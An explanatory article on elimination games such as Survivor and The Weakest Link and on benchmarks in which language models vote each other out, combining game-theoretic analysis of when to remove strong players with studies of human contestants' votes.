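# Strategic voting and threat elimination in language-model elimination games

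## What an elimination game is and how language models play it

An elimination game is a contest in which the remaining players vote each round to remove one of their own, until a single winner is left. The best-known examples are television shows. On *Survivor*, which CBS has broadcast in the United States since 2000, contestants camped in a remote place vote each other out for a prize that has usually been a million dollars. On *The Weakest Link*, a BBC quiz that began the same year, contestants answer questions as a team and vote out a teammate after each round. Since 2025, researchers and developers have run benchmarks in which large language models, the kind of AI system behind ChatGPT and Claude, play such games against each other without human players.

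Elimination games interest people who study language models because each player needs the others to vote against someone else, yet can win only if all of them lose. So the models make promises to each other in private, then cast votes that keep or break them, and the software logs both the promises and the votes.

In an elimination game, all players are openly rivals, with no secret teams, and whether a vote is good depends on what it does for the player who cast it. This excludes some games with voting, such as Werewolf, a party game in which villagers try to vote out werewolves hiding among them. Werewolf players belong to secret teams, so a villager's vote is right only if it targets a werewolf. *SocialGym* (He, Zhou and Sap, 2026), a collection of 22 social games for language models, also puts its version of *Survivor*, an elimination game, in a different family from Werewolf.

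### The parts of the game

Five parts define an elimination game: the field, the talk before the vote, the ballot, the tie-break and the ending.

The field is the set of players at the start, together with whatever they know about each other. The talk can be public, private, both, or absent. On the ballot, each player names another player to eliminate, and whoever receives the most votes is out. The most votes need not be a majority. With eight voters, three votes are enough if nobody else receives more than two. Some designers require a majority, as He and colleagues do in Dead Last, the other elimination game in their collection, so that players have to build a coalition to remove anyone. A tie-break settles rounds in which two players tie for the most votes.

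The winner is chosen from the last two or three players. In many games, the eliminated players return as a jury and choose. In others, the finalists compete head-to-head, or the remaining players hold a last vote. Dead Last has an unusual ending in which the last three players share 100 points only if they all propose the same split.

*Survivor* usually starts with 16 to 20 people, divided into tribes that live in separate camps. They talk all day, in any groups they like. Players vote by secret ballot to eliminate someone, and the host reads aloud the names they wrote down. If there is a tie, they vote again, and only the tied players can be voted out. If the tie remains, the players usually draw coloured rocks, which can eliminate a player who received no votes. At the end of the game, a jury of eliminated contestants picks the winner from two or three finalists.

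*The Weakest Link* had nine contestants in its original British version. The format has no discussion phase. After each round of questions, each contestant writes down the name of the person they want to vote out, and then they reveal their votes one by one. If the vote is tied, the contestant with the best answering record in that round, the "strongest link", decides who goes. The last two contestants play a head-to-head quiz, and the winner takes all the money.

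Both shows make players earn something together before they vote. On *The Weakest Link*, a chain of correct answers builds money, and a wrong answer loses whatever the team has not yet banked in the common pot. On *Survivor*, tribes compete in challenges for roughly the first half of a season, and a tribe that wins immunity skips the vote. Contestants who vote out a strong teammate early therefore end up with a smaller pot or lose more challenges.

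In the two main benchmarks for language models, players produce nothing, jointly or alone, so a skilled player is useful to others only as an ally. Voters also have much less information about the other players. A quiz contestant has watched the others answer questions for several minutes, whereas a model has read some messages and knows something about past votes. That difference matters when comparing the models' behaviour with that of human contestants.

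### A round of the Elimination Game

Lech Mazur, a developer who maintains a series of benchmarks for language models, published the Elimination Game in early 2025. His *Elimination Game Benchmark* describes the rules. Eight models play under the labels P1 to P8, and each can read the public history of the game and the logs of its own private chats.

A round opens with one public statement of at most 80 words from each player. Each player then ranks the others as partners for private talk. Players pair up and exchange messages in three steps, with limits of 70, 50 and 30 words. Part of one message from the model DeepSeek R1 reads, "Vote locked on P1. Ensure P3's vote diverges." When an odd number of players is left, one presumably has no partner, which would be awkward with only three left.

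Then everyone votes in secret and writes down a short reason, called the vote rationale. These rationales are one of the main sources of evidence on why models vote as they do, but the justification a model gives when it casts its ballot may not be what drove its choice.

When a vote ties, the tied players make short statements and the others vote again. If the second vote also ties, the tied player who has received the most votes over the whole game is eliminated. If those totals are equal too, the software picks at random. A round 1 vote that removes nobody can therefore still get its target eliminated in a tie four rounds later.

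After six eliminations, two players remain. They make closing statements, and the six eliminated players then act as a jury and vote one finalist out. With two finalists, this has the same result as voting for a winner, but jurors must name the player who should lose.

By March 2025 the leaderboard covered 24 models, and the most frequent participant had played 502 games. lechmazur also ran a version with only public statements, which removes the private channel players would otherwise use to agree on a target.

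### A round of Agent Island

Connacher Murphy, a research manager at Stanford, built the other main benchmark. *Agent Island* (Murphy, 2026) reports 999 games among 49 models. Each game has seven different models, drawn at random and given anonymous labels such as PXBB or QSZX. They play five elimination rounds and a final.

Each round of this game starts with private conversations called "sidebars". In random order, each player picks one other player for a sidebar, which has a fixed number of alternating messages. A round with seven players therefore has seven sidebars, and a popular player may be in several. Each player then gives a public pitch, again in random order, arguing that it deserves to advance. After the pitches, each player votes privately and gives a rationale. The player with the most votes is eliminated. A random draw breaks any tie, with no second vote.

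In Agent Island, players make deals before they hear the pitches, whereas in the Elimination Game the order is reversed. So a pair in Agent Island may agree on a rule for choosing a target before either has a particular player in mind.

Each round ends with every player updating its memory of the game so far, a step that is not in the published rules of the Elimination Game. Eliminated players do this too, since they will be the jury. After the fifth elimination, the two finalists make their last pitches, and the five eliminated players each vote for a winner. An odd number of jurors prevents the ties that are possible with the Elimination Game's six.

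Murphy described an earlier, simpler version of the game in *Agent Island*, a funding proposal from early 2026 for the same project. In it, five players gave pitches and voted, with no private talk. That version already had what Murphy saw as the central trade-off, that aggressive play may help a player survive the votes but risks alienating those who will choose the winner. The proposal also suggested contests that would temporarily protect a player from elimination, like immunity on *Survivor*, but the game in the paper does not have them.

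### Other games for models

In an earlier attempt, *Outwit, Outplay, Out-Generate*, Thudium, Cimini and colleagues at the University of Pennsylvania placed eight characters in a text world with a camp, a beach and a jungle path. OpenAI's GPT-4 played all of them, each with its own written personality. The characters took five actions per round, mostly conversations, before voting someone out. A jury of eliminated characters chose the winner from the last two.

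Those games cost about $350 each, and the main experiment had 23. Murphy put the cost of a five-player game without private talk at about 67 cents. The two designs are too different to compare directly, but the price gap helps explain why only the later benchmarks have evidence from hundreds of games.

The Buyout Game, a benchmark from 2026, brings money into an elimination game.

### One game, and what to ask of the rest

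Murphy includes excerpts from one game of Agent Island. In a sidebar in round 1, the player ZJLW proposed to XTFR that they ally and target the same person. XTFR had no target yet and suggested that they not vote against each other, and that both vote against whoever gave the weakest or most evasive pitch.

That reply combines two kinds of agreement that are easy to confuse. In a no-vote pact, two players promise not to vote against each other but remain free to vote against anyone else. A voting bloc is a group of two or more players who agree to cast their elimination votes against the same target. PXBB and QSZX argued openly about this distinction in round 3. PXBB, which had promised several players not to vote against them, insisted that these promises were "guardrails" and not a bloc. QSZX had noticed that PXBB and XTFR were using nearly identical phrases, and called it "coordination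 pretending to be principle". QSZX received three of the five votes that round and was eliminated.

By its own account, QSZX received three of the six votes in round 2, when HQKM was eliminated. If that count is right, HQKM must have received the other three, and QSZX survived only because a random draw broke the tie in its favor.

By round 5 only XTFR, PXBB and ZJLW remained. XTFR had renewed no-vote pacts with both of the others in round 3. In round 5, XTFR and PXBB both voted against ZJLW, who was eliminated. An elimination vote is a betrayal if the voter has a pact or shares a bloc with the target. If both of XTFR's pacts still stood, its betrayal was forced, because it could only vote against a pact partner. In round 3, when it could have voted against QSZX or FDDZ instead, the same vote would have been an optional betrayal. XTFR told the jury that its vote proved it put its principles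 above its friendships, but the jury gave the win to PXBB.

One game can't show what models generally do, but it illustrates the most basic question, which is whom they vote to remove. A threat is a player whose survival lowers the voter's own chance of winning, whether through skill, allies or appeal to the jury. A strategic vote is a ballot chosen for its effect on that chance, given how others are likely to vote. The three players who removed QSZX wrote that its pitch dwelt on who was coordinating with whom and lacked substance. They may have recognized a dangerous opponent who had figured out what they were doing, or they may just have disliked the pitch. Their rationales fit either explanation, and telling the two apart takes many games and an independent measure of how strong the target was.

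Another question is whether the deals models make in private turn into blocs that vote together or stay loose pacts like the ones PXBB described. The timing of a betrayal also matters. Any player who reaches the end with a partner may eventually have to turn on that partner, so we learn little about a model from a betrayal with three players left, and much more from one with six left, when it could have voted against an outsider instead. The logs include both the private conversations and the ballots, so researchers can check whether a model cast the vote it promised.

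## When it pays to vote out the strongest player

A player can vote against the same opponent for several reasons. A sincere vote is against someone the voter dislikes and wants gone. A merit vote is against whoever performed worst, regardless of how that affects the voter's own chances. A safe vote follows the majority to avoid standing out. A strategic vote is meant to improve the voter's own chance of winning.

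In round 3 of the game that Murphy excerpts, players gave a mix of these reasons for their votes. FDDZ reasoned strategically when it compared three targets, noted that XTFR would be "slightly safer", and chose ZJLW as the "connective tissue" of the bloc attacking FDDZ's ally QSZX. XTFR and ZJLW gave merit reasons for voting against QSZX. A merit reason can hide a strategic one, particularly if the voter expects to face a jury later. Safe votes are also hard to classify, because a calculating player may well cast one, but they are little evidence of whom the voter fears.

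Voting theorists use "sincere" a little differently, for a voter who backs a favorite without looking ahead. *Sequential Elimination vs. Instantaneous Voting* (Bag, Sabourian and Winter, 2007) shows how sincere voting can eliminate a broadly preferred candidate. Three voters choose among candidates w, x, y and z, and the candidate with the fewest votes leaves each round. The first voter ranks them y, x, z, w, the second z, x, y, w, and the third w, x, z, y. If everyone votes for their favorite, x gets no votes and leaves in the first round, although a majority prefers x to any single rival. Voters who look ahead see that z will win if x leaves. The first and third voters prefer x to z, so they vote for x in the first round, and x wins.

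Players in an elimination game are both voters and candidates, unlike the voters in that example. Each mainly wants to win, so a sincere vote can express little more than dislike.

*Do Large Language Model Voters Strategize?* (2026) describes a cleaner way to identify strategic votes. For each of the 600 voting problems in its benchmark, the evaluator knows in advance the sincere outcome, every ballot that would improve on it, and the best outcome the voter could reach. The evaluator can then classify a model's ballot as sincere, a successful manipulation, or a near miss. In elimination games, researchers can see afterwards how everyone voted, but they have no known outcomes to compare the votes against, because the value of removing a player depends on later rounds that might have gone differently.

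### When a ballot can change who leaves

Whatever the voter's motive, a ballot matters only if changing it could change who leaves. In that round 3 vote, QSZX received three votes, while XTFR and ZJLW received one each. FDDZ's careful comparison made no difference, because QSZX would have left whomever FDDZ chose. ZJLW's ballot did matter, because if ZJLW had voted against XTFR instead, QSZX and XTFR would have tied on two votes and a random draw would have decided between them.

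Pogrebna and Blavatskyy (2009), in *Coordination, Focal Points and Voting in Strategic Situations*, prove that no single voter in *The Weakest Link* can change the outcome if one player has at least three more elimination votes than anyone else. Moving one vote from that player to the runner-up shrinks the gap by two, so the same player is still eliminated. If the gap is only two, the same move creates a tie.

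A pile-on against any player is an equilibrium, meaning that no player gains by changing only their own vote. This holds regardless of the prize or the players' strength. Even a voter who badly wants a different target loses nothing by joining the pile-on.

That makes theory a poor guide to who gets voted out of a large group. To coordinate their votes, players need what the economist Thomas Schelling called a focal point, an option that stands out enough for everyone to expect everyone else to choose it. On *The Weakest Link*, the title and the host both point to the worst performer. XTFR's proposal to vote against the weakest pitch could likewise give a pair of players a focal point.

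A vote that can't change the result can still show loyalty or make an enemy, and in the Elimination Game it adds to the running vote total that can settle a later tie.

### Three players and a head-to-head final

With three players left, a single ballot often matters, and we can work out the incentives exactly. Suppose Ada has strength 3, Ben has strength 2 and Cy has strength 1. They vote one player out, and the other two play a final in which each player's chance of winning is proportional to their strength. Against Ben, for example, Ada wins 3/(3 + 2) = 0.60 of the time. If each player receives one vote, a random draw removes one of the three with equal probability.

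| Result of the vote | Ada's chance of winning | Ben's chance | Cy's chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ada leaves | 0 | 0.67 | 0.33 |
| Ben leaves | 0.75 | 0 | 0.25 |
| Cy leaves | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0 |
| Three-way tie | 0.45 | 0.36 | 0.19 |

Murphy ranks models with the same proportional rule, but applies it to winning a whole game. Murphy estimates a skill of 5.64 for GPT-5.5 and 3.10 for GPT-5.2, the top two models, so GPT-5.5 should win about 64% of matchups between them. Ada's edge over Ben is about the same size.

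Everyone would rather meet the weaker of the two possible opponents. Ben and Cy both want Ada out, and Ada wants Ben out.

Suppose Ben and Cy both vote against Ada, the strongest player. She leaves however she votes, and Ben's chance of winning is 0.67. Now suppose Ben votes against Cy instead. If Ada also voted against Cy, Ben faces her in the final and his chance falls to 0.40. If she voted against Ben, there is a three-way tie and his chance falls to 0.36. Cy's chance would likewise fall, from 0.33 to either 0.25 or 0.19, if Cy switched to voting against Ben. Voting out Ada is therefore an equilibrium however she votes.

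Now suppose Ada and Cy vote against Ben. Ada has her best possible result and no reason to change. Cy has a chance of 0.25 and might do better by switching to Ada. If Ben also votes against Ada, the switch removes her, and Cy's chance rises to 0.33. If Ben votes against Cy, the switch makes a three-way tie, and Cy's chance falls to 0.19. Let p be the probability that Ben votes against Ada. Cy has no reason to switch as long as

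0.333p + 0.194(1 − p) ≤ 0.25,

which works out to p ≤ 0.4. So removing Ben is an equilibrium only if he votes against Cy at least 60% of the time.

It is rather fragile. Ben is leaving anyway, so he gains nothing by voting against Cy. If there is any chance that Cy will switch, Ben does better by voting against Ada, because if Cy does switch, Ada leaves and Ben avoids a tie. In a game with private talk, Ben could tell Cy that he will vote against Ada. If Cy thinks Ben is more than 40% likely to do it, Cy should join him.

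Removing Cy, the weakest player, is never an equilibrium, because however Cy votes, Ada or Ben does better by not voting against Cy. Ada would rather remove Ben, and she keeps voting against Cy only if Cy votes against her at least half the time. Otherwise she does better by joining Cy against Ben. Ben would rather remove Ada, and he keeps voting against Cy only if Cy votes against Ada at most one time in seven.

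Pogrebna and Blavatskyy analyze the same three-player vote with payoffs from the quiz. They find that it can have four equilibria, including one in which the weakest contestant leaves. When the contestants' strengths are 3, 2 and 1, only the two equilibria described above exist.

A three-person duel, or "truel", poses a similar puzzle. *Survival of the strongest in a sequential truel* summarizes the usual result that the two best shots aim at each other, so the worst shot often has the best chance of surviving. In the elimination game, voting out Ada helps Cy too, but it helps Ben more, because Cy still has to win a final.

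### When the players earn the prize together

So far the prize has been fixed. When players build it together, as on *The Weakest Link*, they have a reason to keep a strong player they would rather not face in the final.

Suppose that keeping a strong player for now raises the expected prize from 10 to 14 but cuts your chance of winning it from 0.30 to 0.25. Your expected winnings are 14 × 0.25 = 3.5 if you keep the player and 10 × 0.30 = 3.0 if you vote them out, so keeping them is better. Late in the game, when few questions are left, the same player might raise the prize only from 14 to 14.5. Voting them out is then better, because your expected winnings are 14 × 0.30 = 4.2 without the player and 14.5 × 0.25, or about 3.6, with them.

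The general rule is to keep a strong player only if the prize grows by a larger factor than your chance would grow without them. Here your chance would grow by a factor of 0.30/0.25 = 1.2, so the prize has to rise by more than 20%. Early on it rises by 40%, and late on by less than 4%. (This assumes you care only about your average winnings. Someone who hates risk might remove the strong player sooner.)

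In *Testing Theories of Discrimination*, Levitt (2003) makes the same argument about the American version of the quiz. Levitt estimates that a correct answer in the prime-time show added at least $3,500 to the prize on average, and a contestant who reached the final had answered about 24 questions. Keeping a weak player from the start could therefore cost the others tens of thousands of dollars. By the last vote, a weak player could do little further damage to the prize, and the choice of opponent mattered a great deal. Someone who answers 70% of questions correctly beats someone who answers 50% correctly in about 80% of five-question finals.

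Février and Linnemer (2002), in *Strengths of the "Weakest Link"?*, model the choice more formally. Suppose a weak player beats a strong one a quarter of the time and another weak player half the time. Let m be the money already in the pot and g the money two weak finalists would add in the last team round, both measured as multiples of what a weak and a strong finalist would add in that round, so g is less than 1. The weak player expects 0.25(1 + m) against a strong opponent and 0.5(g + m) against a weak one. Even if g is 0, the strong opponent is the better choice only while m is below 1, so the weak player should want a weak opponent once the pot is larger than what a weak and a strong finalist would add.

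Février and Linnemer's model also has a perverse equilibrium. If players expect the best player to be voted out, everyone answers wrongly on purpose to avoid looking like the best, and the prize stays at zero. French contestants didn't do this, as far as the researchers could tell.

The switch from removing weak players to removing strong ones also lets researchers distinguish dislike of a group from a belief that its members play badly, which was Levitt's reason for studying the show. A voter who dislikes a group will vote against its members early and late, while one who thinks they are bad at quizzes will vote against them early but try to keep them for the final.

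### When a jury chooses the winner

The three-player arithmetic still applies when a jury chooses the winner from the finalists, as in both main benchmarks for language models. But the strongest player, and so the threat, is now whoever the jurors would prefer.

The strongest player need not be the most skilled. Moore and Stearns (2000), in *Law and Economics of Survivor*, suggested after the show's first season that success there might come from careful strategy rather than inherent merit. Suppose Ada is the best strategist of the three but has annoyed everyone, while Cy is well liked. Their strengths before a jury are 1 for Ada, 2 for Ben and 3 for Cy. Ben should now vote against Cy, which gives him a 0.67 chance of winning. If he instead removes Ada because she is the better strategist, his chance is 0.40.

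A jury can also turn a modest advantage into a large one. With the original strengths, if each of five jurors independently prefers Ada to Ben with probability 0.60, Ada wins a majority 68% of the time. Against Cy, her 75% chance with each juror becomes a 90% chance of winning. Cy's chance of winning would be about 10% against Ada and 21% against Ben, so removing Ada instead of Ben roughly doubles it. In the head-to-head final, the same choice improved Cy's chance by only a third. With this jury, removing Ben is no longer an equilibrium, though the margin is very small.

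Real jurors aren't independent, since they have all played the same game and may share grudges. Players have to guess throughout the game how jurors will vote, and every elimination adds another juror. If Ben and Cy vote Ada out, one of them will need to win over a jury that includes her.

### The prediction for language models

Players in the Elimination Game and Agent Island don't build a shared prize, so language models have no prize-related reason to spare strong players early. The prediction to test is that models that vote strategically and can tell who is strong won't start by removing weak players and switch to strong ones later, as a contestant on *The Weakest Link* should.

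Murphy's skill estimates can be used to estimate how much an early vote against the strongest player might be worth. In a seven-player game with GPT-5.5, which has a skill of 5.64, and six models with a skill of 1, each of the six would win 8.6% of the time if chances were proportional to skill. Under the same assumption, voting out GPT-5.5 first would raise each weaker model's chance to 16.7%, while voting out one of the six would raise each remaining weaker model's chance to only 9.4%.

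The calculation assumes that GPT-5.5's skill stays the same however many votes it attracts, which can't be quite right. Murphy's estimates come from wins in games where players could vote GPT-5.5 out, so they already reflect how well it avoids being voted out. Still, the prediction is easy to check. If models recognize threats and act on them, the strongest player should leave first more often than it would under random voting, which is one in seven games of Agent Island and one in eight of the Elimination Game.

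With a fixed prize, merit votes and strategic votes are easier to tell apart because they tend to have opposite targets from the first round, at least if a good performance is a sign of strength. But Levitt's method of detecting dislike no longer works, because it relies on incentives reversing during the game.

### Reasons to spare the strongest player

One objection is that players may not know who is strong. By the first vote in Agent Island, models have seen only one pitch from each anonymous opponent and perhaps a few private messages. Waiting a round or two would tell them more, and voting out a strong player in round 4 keeps it out of the final just as well as doing so in round 1. The strong player might also hide its ability, as in the quiz equilibrium where everyone answers wrongly. But if voters simply didn't know who was strong, their votes should be scattered. Ignorance doesn't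 explain why they would consistently vote out the player with the weakest pitch, since the little evidence they have suggests that player is the smallest threat.

A more interesting objection is that a strong player can shield the voter. Add Zoe, with strength 4, to Ada, Ben and Cy, go back to a head-to-head final, and assume that whenever three players are left, the two weaker ones remove the strongest. Working backwards, as Bag and colleagues do, we can see what each possible first elimination leads to:

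- If Zoe leaves first, Ada is the strongest of the remaining three, so she leaves next. Ben then wins with probability 0.67 and Cy with probability 0.33.
- If Ada leaves first, Zoe leaves next, and Ben and Cy have the same chances as before.
- If Ben leaves first, Zoe leaves next, and Ada beats Cy with probability 0.75.
- If Cy leaves first, Zoe leaves next, and Ada beats Ben with probability 0.60.

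Ada therefore needs Zoe to survive the first vote. Without Zoe, she becomes the next target and has no chance of winning. Ben and Cy gain equally from removing Ada or Zoe, so they have no reason to start with Zoe. The strongest player is thus no more obvious a target than the second strongest, even though everyone votes strategically and there is no jointly earned prize. This weakens the prediction that strategic players will vote out the strongest player in early rounds, because a model that spares a strong player may be planning further ahead than one that votes that player out.

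Strong players may also protect each other. *Survival of the strongest in a sequential truel* constructs an equilibrium in which the two better shots in a three-way duel hold their fire and leave the weakest to shoot at one of them. The best shot then has the highest chance of surviving, contrary to the usual result. This equilibrium requires a particular order of play and the option not to shoot, and a simultaneous vote has neither. But two strong models could achieve something similar by agreeing not to vote against each other.

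Finally, a failed vote can bring revenge. Levitt points out that the person most likely to retaliate is the target of the vote, who stays in the game unless it succeeds. Pogrebna and Blavatskyy found that quiz contestants tended to vote against people who had earlier voted against them. Voting against the strongest player can be even riskier on *The Weakest Link*, because the best performer in the round breaks ties. Février and Linnemer describe a vote with one strong and two weak players in which each weak player votes against the other, although both would rather remove the strong one. If just one of them switches, the best possible result is a tie, which the strong player breaks by removing whoever switched.

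Random tie-breaks and secret ballots should make an attack less dangerous in Agent Island, but players can still reveal their votes. In round 3 of Murphy's sample game, PXBB and XTFR each told QSZX that they had voted against QSZX the round before. QSZX still made a pact with PXBB not to vote against each other, but it voted against XTFR and gave XTFR's earlier vote as one of its reasons.

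## Whom human contestants vote out, early and late

For more than two decades, television contestants have voted each other out with real money at stake, and economists and psychologists have recorded thousands of their votes. Most of this research uses *The Weakest Link* because researchers can count each contestant's right and wrong answers. These counts measure strength independently of who survived the votes, unlike Murphy's skill estimates for language models.

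In theory, quiz contestants should vote out weak players while the group is still building the prize, then strong ones just before the final. In practice, they vote out weak players early very reliably, but vote out strong players late much less often than they should.

### Early votes go to the weak

Levitt had recordings of 161 American episodes, 25 from a prime-time version with eight contestants and 136 from a daytime version with six. They contain 3,273 votes. Everyone casts one vote per round, so the average contestant also receives one. Levitt estimated how the number of votes a contestant received changed with their share of correct answers, controlling for age, sex, race, occupation and region.

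In the early rounds, a contestant one standard deviation below average (worse than roughly five players in six) received about one vote more than a contestant equally far above average. That gap is very large, since the average was one vote. In the middle rounds, the gap was 0.82 votes, and a bad record from previous rounds added 0.25.

In *Games and Discrimination*, Antonovics, Arcidiacono and Walsh (2005) found much the same in 103 American episodes. In the first round of the daytime show, contestants voted out the weakest of the six players more than half the time and the strongest only 4% of the time. Random voting would have removed each player about 17% of the time.

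The British votes are even more lopsided. Pogrebna and Blavatskyy transcribed 100 episodes from 2005, with 900 contestants and 4,200 votes. They ranked the players in each round by their correct answers so far, giving later questions more weight because they were harder. Then they looked for decisive votes, in which one player led by at least three ballots, so no single voter could have changed the result.

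| Round | Voters | Episodes with a decisive vote | Decisive votes against the weakest player |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 | 73 | 66 (90%) |
| 2 | 8 | 50 | 40 (80%) |
| 3 | 7 | 42 | 32 (76%) |
| 4 | 6 | 45 | 29 (64%) |
| 5 | 5 | 19 | 12 (63%) |

The drop from 73 episodes to 19 is partly due to the smaller number of voters. With nine voters, four votes against one person can be enough if the others scatter, whereas with five, everyone except the target has to agree. The last column is better evidence of a change in behaviour. If the targets of decisive votes were chosen at random, the weakest player would be the target more often as the group shrank, but here the weakest is the target less often.

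British contestants coordinated like this in the first round without any discussion, and producers monitored the two-hour session in which they met beforehand. "Vote for the weakest" is a strong focal point. American contestants may have made some secret deals. In roughly a fifth of Levitt's episodes, a group of players voted against the same sequence of targets in the opening rounds, which could be a voting bloc or a coincidence. Excluding those episodes changed the results very little.

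These early votes are weaker evidence about strategy than they may seem, because merit votes, safe votes and strategic votes all have the same target. Contestants also reacted to things a ranking leaves out. In the first five British rounds, they tended to vote against people whose wrong answers had lost the team unbanked money. In rounds 3 to 5, they were also more likely to vote against people standing further away from them, which is hard to explain as any kind of strategy.

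### The last vote before the final

At the last vote, three contestants remain and the incentive to face a weak opponent is strongest. In the episodes Levitt studied, the finalist with the better record going into the final won 64% of the time, so contestants with good records should have attracted extra votes.

In the last vote, a contestant's performance in earlier rounds made no difference to the number of votes they received. Performance in the current round still mattered a little, but the worse player received about 0.2 more votes, the opposite of what threat elimination would predict. Levitt's full set of variables accounts for 39% of the variation in votes in the early rounds and only 9% in the last vote.

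In the last British vote, two contestants joined against the strongest player in 23% of episodes, against the second-ranked player in 32% and against the weakest in 37%. The remaining 8% were three-way ties. Pogrebna and Blavatskyy also list how often each combination of votes occurred, from which we can work out what each contestant did:

| Voter | Voted against the stronger rival | Voted against the weaker rival |
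|---|---|---|
| Strongest player | 48% | 52% |
| Second-ranked player | 38% | 62% |
| Weakest player | 42% | 58% |

Of the 300 votes, 128 (43%) went against the stronger of the voter's two rivals, compared with the 50% expected from random voting.

Antonovics and colleagues found no stage of the American game at which the strongest player was more likely to leave than the weakest. They doubt Levitt's assumption that the incentives fully reverse at some point. After the last vote, the two finalists play another round as a team before they face each other, so a weak partner still costs a finalist money. The American producers dropped this round towards the end of Levitt's sample. In the British game, money banked in that round counts triple.

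This objection explains some of the British votes but not the most puzzling ones. Pogrebna and Blavatskyy compared the money that contestants won after each possible elimination. The strongest player had little reason to prefer one opponent over the other, and a fairly cautious one would have done better to keep the second-ranked player, so we should expect the strongest player's votes to split about evenly. But the other two contestants did better when the strongest player left, and they voted against that player only 40% of the time.

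Contestants did turn against one group at the end, people with doctorates (including medical doctors), whom Levitt identified from their stated occupations. In the early rounds, doctorate holders received about 0.25 fewer votes per round than people with other levels of education, even after Levitt adjusted for how well they had answered. In the last vote, they received about 0.15 more. Theory predicts this switch, but doctorate holders were only 3.6% of contestants, or about 37 people, and few of them can have reached the last vote.

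Contestants aged 50 or over, by contrast, received more votes than their answers warranted at every stage, including an extra 0.42 in the last vote. Only one of the seven who reached a final won, so anyone who wanted an easy opponent should have kept older players in. Levitt concludes that other contestants disliked playing with them.

### Whether contestants were randomizing

Pogrebna and Blavatskyy think contestants in the last vote were playing a mixed-strategy equilibrium, where each player picks a target at random, with probabilities that leave the others nothing to gain by changing their own. Contestants don't have to randomize deliberately, as long as the other players can't predict their votes.

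They compared this with three simpler equilibria, in each of which two players always vote against the same person. If all 100 trios had played the same one, it could account for at most 23, 32 or 37 episodes, depending on the target. The mixed equilibrium can produce any combination of votes, so they limited it to predicting each combination no more often than it occurred. It could then account for at most 60 episodes. Their statistical model of individual votes also did hardly better than chance in the last two rounds, which they take as further support.

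The test is generous, however. In the best fit, the second-ranked player votes against the strongest 15% of the time and the weakest player does so 16% of the time, whereas the real figures were 38% and 42%. The votes also don't look independent. If each contestant had voted at random with the frequencies in the table above, about 24 episodes in 100 would have ended in a three-way tie, but only eight did. It seems more likely that different trios settled on different targets, using cues that the ranking doesn't capture.

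The second-ranked player's votes are hard to explain on any reading. Second-ranked players voted to remove the weakest player in 62% of episodes, even though this left them with only a 23% chance of winning the prize against the strongest. Pogrebna and Blavatskyy could fit these votes to the standard theory of risky choice only by assuming that the second-ranked player seeks risk while the other two are somewhat cautious, and they see no obvious reason for this difference.

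They prefer a psychological explanation, that people treat small chances as larger than they are. If a 23% chance feels much larger, facing the strongest player looks less foolish. With this assumption, all three contestants can have the same attitude to risk, and the mixed equilibrium accounts for up to 56 episodes. This is a modest improvement on the 51 it accounted for with the risk-loving second player, and it comes from the same generous test.

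### Revenge

When quiz contestants explain their votes, they often mention earlier votes against them. Levitt estimates that a contestant received between 0.09 and 0.27 extra votes in the current round for each surviving opponent they had previously tried to vote out. The effect was largest in the middle rounds and smallest in the last vote.

Studies that follow individual voters also find strong effects. Antonovics and colleagues estimate that in the second round of the American daytime show, a contestant's odds of voting against an opponent were roughly four times as high if that opponent had voted against them in round 1. Pogrebna and Blavatskyy found that in the last vote of the British show, each earlier vote from an opponent nearly doubled the odds of voting against that opponent. They also found a clear effect in every other round after the first except round 6.

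Revenge can be rational in the last vote, even though it can't deter anyone when there are no later votes to influence. A player's past votes are a clue to how they will vote now, which matters when three players are left. Suppose Ben votes against Ada and Cy votes against Ben. Ada should vote against Ben, which removes him, because a vote against Cy would produce a three-way tie that might remove her. So if Ben has voted against Ada before and she expects him to do it again, voting against him can be good strategy as well as revenge.

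### When the finalists share the prize

Valenzuela and Raghubir, in *The Role of Strategy in Mixed-Gender Group Interactions*, changed the incentive directly. They showed parts of an American episode to 67 students at Berkeley, then asked them to imagine playing and write down whom they would vote out each round and why. About half the students read the usual rules, under which the winner takes all the money, and the others read that the two finalists would split it equally.

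In the first two rounds, nearly all the students gave poor performance as a reason for their votes, and only 13% called anyone a threat. In the last two rounds, their reasons depended on how the prize was awarded. In the round before the final vote, 76% of the winner-takes-all group said they voted someone out for being a threat, compared with 30% of the group whose finalists shared the prize. In the final vote, the figures were 94% and 45%.

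So people can see why a strong opponent becomes dangerous, and many of them stop worrying when the danger goes away. But the students had an easier task than real contestants. They didn't have to face a host or predict how others would vote, and the researchers told them to imagine having "perfect information" about everyone's performance. The researchers also reminded the first group, just before they chose, that the losing finalist would go home with nothing. And the votes were hypothetical, so the students could act on a good reason without any consequences for themselves.

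### Men, women and the merge on *Survivor*

Valenzuela and Raghubir also studied 20 broadcast episodes, in which the worst performer of the round left in only 53 of 120 rounds. Fifteen of the 20 finals were between a man and a woman, and women won six of those. The researchers suggest that men kept weaker women in the game as easy opponents, a motive they call threat reduction in *Male Female Dynamics in Groups* (Raghubir and Valenzuela, 2010). But in Levitt's much larger sample, women received about as many votes as men at every stage, including the last.

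Antonovics and colleagues found instead that women voted against men more often than against other women in the first round. In a daytime game with three men and three women who had all answered equally well, they estimate that a woman would vote against any particular man 23% of the time and any particular woman 15% of the time. Men had not performed worse, and the women's votes didn't converge on particular men, as they would have if the women had voted as a bloc. The researchers conclude that women simply preferred to play with other women. The preference faded in later rounds, when acting on it would have cost more.

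*Survivor* has a sharper turning point than the quiz: the merge, when the producers combine the tribes into one. From then on, contestants compete for individual immunity, which protects only the winner, and strong players become threats rather than assets.

*Survivor* contestants have no quiz scores to rank them by, so researchers have compared groups. If voters think members of a group are weak, they should vote against them before the merge and spare them afterwards. Wall (2011), in *Outwit, outplay, outcast?*, found that both men and women voted this way towards women. Neither sex consistently voted against the other, which counts against simple dislike as the explanation. If Wall is right, *Survivor* contestants make the full switch from targeting players they think are weak to sparing them, which quiz contestants mostly fail to do, but they judge weakness by a stereotype.

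*Surviving Racism and Sexism* (O'Mara Kunz, Howell and Beasley, 2023) examined how far 731 contestants got over 40 seasons. Women were 72% more likely than men to be the first person out of their tribe, and contestants of color were 59% more likely than white contestants, according to *'The tribe has spoken'*, a summary from the Association for Psychological Science. Both groups were over 30% less likely to reach the merge. Among those who reached it, neither race nor gender affected the chance of becoming a finalist. In the jury vote, women were 63% less likely to win against a man.

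So the early disadvantage disappeared after the merge but didn't turn into the advantage that Wall's result might lead us to expect. The two studies measure different things, votes received and rounds survived, and women who survive the tribal stage may be stronger players than those who don't.

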